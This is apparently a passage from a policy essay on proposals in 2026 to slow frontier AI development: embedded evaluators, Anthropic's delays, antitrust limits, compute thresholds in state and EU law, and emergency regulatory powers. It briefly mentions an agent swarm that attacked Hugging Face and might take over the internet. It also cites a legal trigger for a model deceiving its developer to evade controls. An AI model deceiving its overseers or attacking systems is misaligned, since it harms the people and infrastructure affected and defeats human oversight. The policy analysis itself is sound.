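On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the whole industry slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to keep training models, but slowly enough to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps:

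- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team lasting, employee-like access, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

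Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies would need government support.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Only Altman made a specific promise. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added, "we will do the same".

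OpenAI acted on this promise two months later. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. Its rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and include "cool off periods". Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. The White House Accord of September encouraged similar steps across the industry.

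Amodei therefore got one rival to match him without any contract. But this was the easiest promise to match, because letting evaluators in doesn't by itself delay a model. Berkowitz also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt.

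### What Anthropic has agreed to delay

Anthropic met part of that challenge on 30 November, when Amodei published his sequel. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the company's new measures and notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. Three of the measures slow Anthropic down directly.

| Measure | What it delays | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Using a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model | No date given |
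| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for the next model, from November to January | Other research and development | After at least six weeks, with a possible extension |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal use | When Anthropic's filters against misuse have improved |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

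None of these measures has a known clause that ends it when a rival advances. Anthropic hardly needs one, because it can stop an experiment at any time without breaking a promise. The 14-day wait might also lapse because of its wording. If a model "advances the frontier" only when it is better than every other company's models, then after a rival's jump, Anthropic's next model might not qualify, and the company could start using it without waiting. Anthropic could prevent this by applying the wait to any model that is better than its own previous best.

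Amodei proposes that the law require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), he thinks even 14 days helps because it prevents a new model from starting to improve its successor the moment its own training ends, and gives people some time to study the model first.

A short wait also makes sense for a company that has to go first. In the games above, a company that slows down alone loses 1 compared with racing. If it slows down a tenth as much, it risks only about 0.1, and it can take another small step once its rival has matched the first. But several small steps may not add up to much before the danger arrives.

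Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long the measures would delay AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts supplied the figures for Gan's model of pauses. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

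Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a late model can lose customers even if the research that leads to dangerous capabilities has barely slowed. But investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining a set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking the company's training plans from before the announcement. Without such a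 check, rivals can't tell how much Anthropic has given up, or how much they would have to give up to match it.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied a few hours later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company proposed two principles for the whole industry. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. The essay refers to perplexity, the measure Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier.

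Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The criticism is too harsh on the threshold principle, which has the same form as an if-then commitment, but it is fair to the other principle, because an evolving limit restrains nobody until someone has the authority to set it.

Neither principle obliges OpenAI to wait before using a new model in its own research, so OpenAI has not matched Anthropic's latest step, although it did match the one on evaluators. It had already paused twice that year after its own incidents, and may have felt that it had done its share. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The article also predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier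 developer to agree.

### The law against agreeing to slow down

An assurance contract between AI companies might be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they condemn agreements to limit output whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors promise one another not to develop or sell certain products.

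Courts may not accept safety as a defense. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause aimed at preventing a catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation, and possibly triple damages, to find out.

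The legal risk of such commitments depends on their design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notify other developers, who would then pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the danger was under control. This scheme raises little legal concern if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. A formal contract among the companies is much riskier. Having each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

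The law therefore conflicts with the logic of the second game. The binding promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold are also the evidence a prosecutor would use to prove an unlawful agreement. An expected legal cost of 1 would be enough to make a company refuse to sign unless it thought its rival probably would too.

Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without officials taking part. The European Union cannot grant such a waiver. Constantin explains that it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only guidance since then protecting standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Until the law changes, the safest method is the one Anthropic and OpenAI used for evaluators, in which one company acts and announces it, and the other independently decides to do the same. This works for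 promises worth keeping even if no other company follows, but not for a long pause.

Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies. Competitors often have selfish reasons for agreeing to produce less, and a loose exemption could protect an ordinary cartel.

### Would a slowdown freeze the leader's lead?

A company that is ahead has the most to gain if everyone slows down by the same amount. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but not worried enough to have postponed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Some social media users quoted by InfoQ were more cynical and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting protection from Google, open-weight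 developers and China. Such comments are not evidence of the companies' motives, but the distrust they show can by itself keep competitors from signing.

A follower might have good reason to refuse a slowdown that preserves today's order. If the slowdown divides the total gain of 8 into 6.5 for the leader and 1.5 for the follower, the follower would rather race and get 2. The leader can get the follower to sign only by giving up some of its advantage, for example by waiting longer than the follower. Anthropic's measures do something like this, since for now it has delayed only its own next model. That would be an odd way to begin if Anthropic just wanted to protect its lead.

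Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Karpf expects that evaluators who sit beside staff earning five times as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

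OpenAI's cool-off periods are a partial answer, if they are long enough to stop evaluators from going straight to a job at the company. METR has also shown some independence. Even in its redacted November report, it was franker about Anthropic's acceleration than Anthropic was in its own public report. Under an agreement between companies, evaluators would not need the power to punish a company that cheated. They would only have to tell the others, which could respond by speeding up. But no such agreement exists yet, so for now evaluators can put pressure on a company only through publicity.

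Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind Amodei's plan in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that its example draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are, in his view, woefully inadequate. He adds that a company in second place can also set a good example. Amodei admits this, but says that the leader does more to raise the others' standards, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it hasn't.

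A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If the company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well when it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, stopping alone would make matters worse. But Felstead notes that each company may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude, by the same reasoning, that it should keep going. At least some of them must be wrong, but all of them would benefit from a joint slowdown that raised the chance of success to, say, 90 percent.

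### What if the jump comes from outside?

An agreement also has to stay useful when a company that never signed it makes an advance. Developers of open-weight models are the most difficult outsiders, because they can't take back weights they have published. Many of the strongest of these developers are Chinese, so an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind them.

Amodei accepts that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If the American companies halved their speed and the Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would be gone in 12 to 24 months. Lifland doubts this is enough time. He expects that making the risks very small would take many years, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the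 time to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

An assurance contract that lapsed when an outsider caught up would start all the signatories racing at the most dangerous moment. The escalator clause in the London naval treaty of 1930 is a better model, because it loosened the limits by a stated amount without ending the treaty. AI companies could do the same with a waiting period. If two evaluators confirmed that an outsider had come within, say, three months of the signatories, the wait could fall from 60 days to 30 for all of them, while inspections and protections against loss of control stayed in force. The signatories would lose some of the delay, but they would still have an agreement to build on if the outsider fell back or decided to join.

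## What can governments do that companies cannot?

A government can require every company in its territory to keep the same safeguard, including those that would rather race than sign an assurance contract. A company then loses no customers to domestic rivals by keeping the safeguard, because those rivals have to keep it too. It also doesn't risk an antitrust case, because it is obeying a law rather than making an agreement with competitors.

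A law is also harder to abandon than a company's promise. Anthropic needs only its board's approval to change its policy, but repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. Weaker kinds of public rule, such as executive orders, give less protection. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share the results of safety tests with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

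The same obstacles make a law slow to correct. Suppose a rule fits the technology for 12 months on average after each revision, then stays out of date until someone fixes it. The rule is out of date 8 percent of the time if a fix takes one month, 20 percent if it takes three months, and 60 percent if it takes 18. A company can rewrite its policy within a month, while a legislature may well need 18 months. But a company under pressure from a rival can also use that speed to weaken its policy.

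Governments sometimes postpone a law before it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in August 2026, and on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, after the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The duties concern particular uses of AI more than frontier models, but the delay shows a weakness of having one rule for everyone. Postponing the rule releases every company at once, which does not happen when one company drops its own promise.

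### Computing power as a legal threshold

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving work from pretraining to later stages, though it can by training more efficiently.

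Anthropic seems to have done so without trying. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). But Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, according to a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

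According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. A lower threshold might not have covered the attack either, because California requires an incident report only in a few cases, such as deaths, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

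Any fixed threshold will have this problem as methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year as the year before to reach a given ability. An ability that takes 10^26 operations when a law passes will take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A threshold of 10^25 would also stop covering the ability after about two years.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he thinks it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected to a draft federal bill with this threshold, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

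Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, which will let many more companies afford a training run of 10^25 operations. Meanwhile, models just below any fixed threshold will become more dangerous. The law would then cover more companies far from the frontier while still missing some at the frontier.

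To protect small companies, California and New York add a second condition, which limits most of the duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This is sensible in ordinary times but awkward after a capability jump, because the company that makes the jump could be a start-up. That start-up would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it would not need a safety framework. Neither law sets a fine for smaller developers that break their duties.

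The EU's AI Act is more flexible on this point. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model equally capable. It can change the threshold too, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months.

### What the rules require after a sudden advance

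| Instrument | Takes effect | Who can move the threshold | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | The legislature | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | The legislature | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
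| White House Accord | September 2026 | No threshold announced | None |

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes a voluntary policy legally binding, at least until the company changes it. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could relax a safeguard on the day of a rival's launch and explain the change a month later. By contrast, members of the 1936 naval treaty had to give their reasons and then wait three months before acting. SB 53 also sets no test for a good justification, so "a rival has released a better model" would presumably be enough.

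The fines are too small to hold a company to its framework by themselves. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If a month's delay would cost it $100 million, and it has a 50% chance of being caught breaking its framework, only a fine above $200 million would deter it. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, which is above that threshold.

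SB 53 contains no competitor clause. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes a model's advice on weapons if the same information is publicly available, but this exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is another AI model. A company therefore can't make the common argument that its own model poses no such risk because a rival has carelessly released one that gives the same advice. The company could still write a competitor clause into its framework, and California would then enforce the framework with that clause in it.

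Officials can't adjust California's threshold themselves. The state's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those are good aims, but they favour a threshold based on computing power over one based on capability, since nobody knows a model's test scores before it is trained.

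The RAISE Act copies most of these provisions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office require more reporting, so it could ask companies for new information soon after a jump. The office has no express power to change the 10^26 threshold. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state's law allows officials to stop a release because a model is dangerous.

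In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter comes closest to naming a rival's jump as a trigger for review. A signatory must reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has undermined the framework. These grounds can include a serious incident with a similar model or a safeguard that has become less effective. The company must then record what it changed and why.

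The Code also lets a signatory do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model on the market whose risks are already acceptable. The signatory must know the reference model well, so it is usually one of the signatory's own. Unlike a competitor clause, this rule compares the signatory's model with a safe one rather than with a careless rival's.

The White House Accord is quicker to change than any of these laws. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The original text had four commitments and no dates. Nine weeks later, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had accepted deadlines. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each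 is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting at which an independent board committee reviews compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish anything. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in strict rules for auditors, but the question is fair because a company could hire a lenient auditor and still meet the deadline. The published deadlines also don't cover what a company should do if a rival leaps ahead. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House has considered making the Accord binding. The government could then add a provision for a rival's leap, but some of the speed would be lost.

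### When is a broken promise deceptive?

The US government can already penalise a company for breaking a voluntary promise, because the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It has long applied this standard to privacy policies. A company may be free not to have such a policy, but if it tells customers that it won't share their data and then shares it, the commission can sue.

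A claim about present practice, such as "we test every model for dangerous biological abilities before release", fits this rule well. A promise about the future is harder to prosecute. If a company sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind openly, it may not have deceived anyone. Its legal risk would be greater if it had never meant to pause, or if it kept advertising the promise after it stopped keeping it. The company might also argue that a promise about catastrophic risk didn't influence anyone's decision to buy a coding assistant, although the commission normally presumes that explicit claims matter to customers.

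In a first case, the Federal Trade Commission generally obtains an order telling the company to stop the conduct, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the commission accused it of misleading users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. Such an order can make abandoning a safety promise far more expensive than anything in SB 53 does. But the process takes years, and a company may have only weeks to respond to a rival's capability jump.

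Such penalties can also discourage companies from making promises. Suppose a specific promise would bring a company goodwill worth 3, but there is a 20 percent chance that it will have to break the promise and pay a penalty of 20. The expected penalty is 4, so the company is better off promising nothing. It could also make a vague promise that is almost impossible to break, such as to "strive" for safety. SB 53 creates the same incentive, because a looser framework gives a company less to violate. The law limits this by requiring every framework to cover ten topics, but a company can cover a topic without committing itself to much.

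OpenAI may keep its voluntary practices out of its legal framework partly to limit its legal liability, though it could equally be doing so for convenience. A government that wants companies to go beyond the minimum could penalise them only when they depart from a voluntary commitment without announcing it. The company in the example above would then make the promise, because it could avoid the penalty by giving notice. It would have to give notice before the change, or customers would still be relying on a promise it no longer kept.

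### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has an unusually good procedure for keeping up with new evidence. Governments first agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. They also agreed that expert panels would review the evidence at least every four years and that members could tighten the limits at an ordinary meeting.

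Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that wants a tighter limit must have its proposal circulated six months before the meeting. If the members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member, even those that voted against it. Members used this procedure in 1990 to turn the planned halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996.

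Only limits on chemicals already in the treaty can change this way. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI law could similarly let a regulator move a threshold for a known danger within months, but require a vote in the legislature to add a new kind of danger. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, whose updated version adds a new category of catastrophic risk, from AI that improves itself. Under this division, adding that category would need a vote in the legislature.

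The Protocol also dealt with countries that might stay outside. Much like an assurance contract, it took effect only once countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's use had joined, and members then restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. But its success is only limited evidence that a similar agreement would work for AI. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and inspectors could measure them. Manufacturers also found substitutes that did the same job, whereas a weaker AI model does not replace a stronger one in the same way.

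### Powers that wait for an emergency

A standby power is a legal power that officials hold in advance but may use only after a defined event. The Federal Aviation Administration used one on 13 March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash. The agency needed no new law, and its order covered every airline at once. But a standby power helps only if officials are willing to use it. The agency had not grounded the aircraft after the first crash, and after the second it acted two days later than China.

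No American official has a comparable power over a dangerous AI model under the state laws described above. Anthropic wants California to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). In November, California proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues.

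Governments can use a power to stop the sale of dangerous models faster and more fairly if the tests are agreed in advance. If a law says only that officials may stop a "dangerous" model, they will argue with the company about what that means while the model stays on sale. The law could instead name the testing organisation, the tasks, the result that counts as a failure and the number of days allowed. Companies could then run the same tests and fix their models before release. But companies can train their models for published tests, so the testers could publish the abilities they measure and keep the exact questions secret.

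The federal government seems to have kept too much secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept the framework confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked the president to publish it. A company that doesn't know the standard can't prepare for it, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

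The same order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to work with volunteers from industry on finding and repairing software flaws. No single company could provide this. If a rival suddenly released a model that was very good at finding such flaws, the group could help banks and power companies repair their software, which would reduce the harm without anyone having to stop the model.

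Emergency powers should expire soon after officials use them. An order to suspend a model may rest on a single test, and single tests are often wrong, so the order might last 14 days unless a court extends it on better evidence. A law requiring permanent safeguards, such as basic protection against weapons advice, should stay in force unless legislators vote to change it, with reviews at fixed dates. If it expired every three years, companies would have a regular chance to lobby against it, and one of those dates might fall just after a rival's jump. To give the reviews some force, legislators can let the regulator's recommendation take effect after, say, 90 days unless they vote against it.

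### Rivals beyond the border

People who oppose regulation often point to China. Sacks has called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation, and tied removing it to winning the AI race. An American law can't slow a laboratory in Beijing, so if it slows American ones, the most powerful AI might belong to an authoritarian government. Open-weight models make this worry more pressing. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

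How much a law would reduce that lead depends on what it delays. If every American model had to wait two months for testing before release, while its developer continued training the next one, American products would reach customers two months later, but the delay would not grow with each new model. A law that slowed research itself would reduce the lead further every month. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against a long halt in training than against tests before release.

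Supporters of regulation add that some rules protect the American lead. A Chinese developer that stole an American company's weights would catch up immediately, so a law requiring better security could preserve that lead without hindering research much. China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment, but its rules are mostly about controlling content, so they give an American company little assurance that a Chinese rival would hold back a dangerous model.

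A country can still regulate what foreign companies do inside it. The RAISE Act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. Such regulation works for a service a company runs on its own machines, but not for weights that anyone can download. A ban would stop most American businesses from using a Chinese open-weight model, but a criminal could still copy it. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models. Masnick (2026), who opposes such limits, describes an open letter against them that Nvidia organised. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

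That leaves an agreement with China as the only way to bind both countries' developers. Many proposals for one rely on inspectors watching large data centres, since computing power is easier to see than software. If a developer can build a frontier model with less than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic did, inspectors have to watch smaller data centres too. backslashN calls this "really bad news" for such agreements. The problem is less severe if the strongest models still need more computing power, but better methods will presumably reduce that need too. In 2026 China joined the other G20 members in endorsing a set of principles on AI, which shows that the two governments can still sign a common text. But the principles are not binding, and they discourage members from creating new regulators.

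### Lobbying and overreach

If a regulator can move a threshold, companies will lobby over every move. A large company that already does extensive testing might favour a lower threshold because it would burden smaller competitors. Frequent reviews also favour companies that can afford full-time lobbyists over members of the public, who may not hear about a change until later. These are good reasons to limit how a regulator can adjust a rule, though fixed rules don't prevent lobbying either, and the EU postponed dates that were fixed in law.

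Overreach may be the more serious risk. An official who can block a model could do so to punish a company for criticising the government or to favour a competitor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the government block models, but only for four specific dangers and with protection against political favouritism. He also admits that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. A regulator with flexible powers can make the same mistake more often.

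A legislature can reduce both risks by limiting what the regulator may change. It could, for example, let the regulator set a threshold only between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, require it to publish its evidence, and give companies a quick appeal to a court. It could also make loosening slower than tightening, since a rule that is too strict for three months usually does less harm than one that is too weak. But restrictions would then accumulate, because every scare would add one and few people would have a reason to remove it. An emergency restriction could therefore expire after six months unless the regulator confirms it through the ordinary procedure, with public comment and a new review of whether the danger remains.
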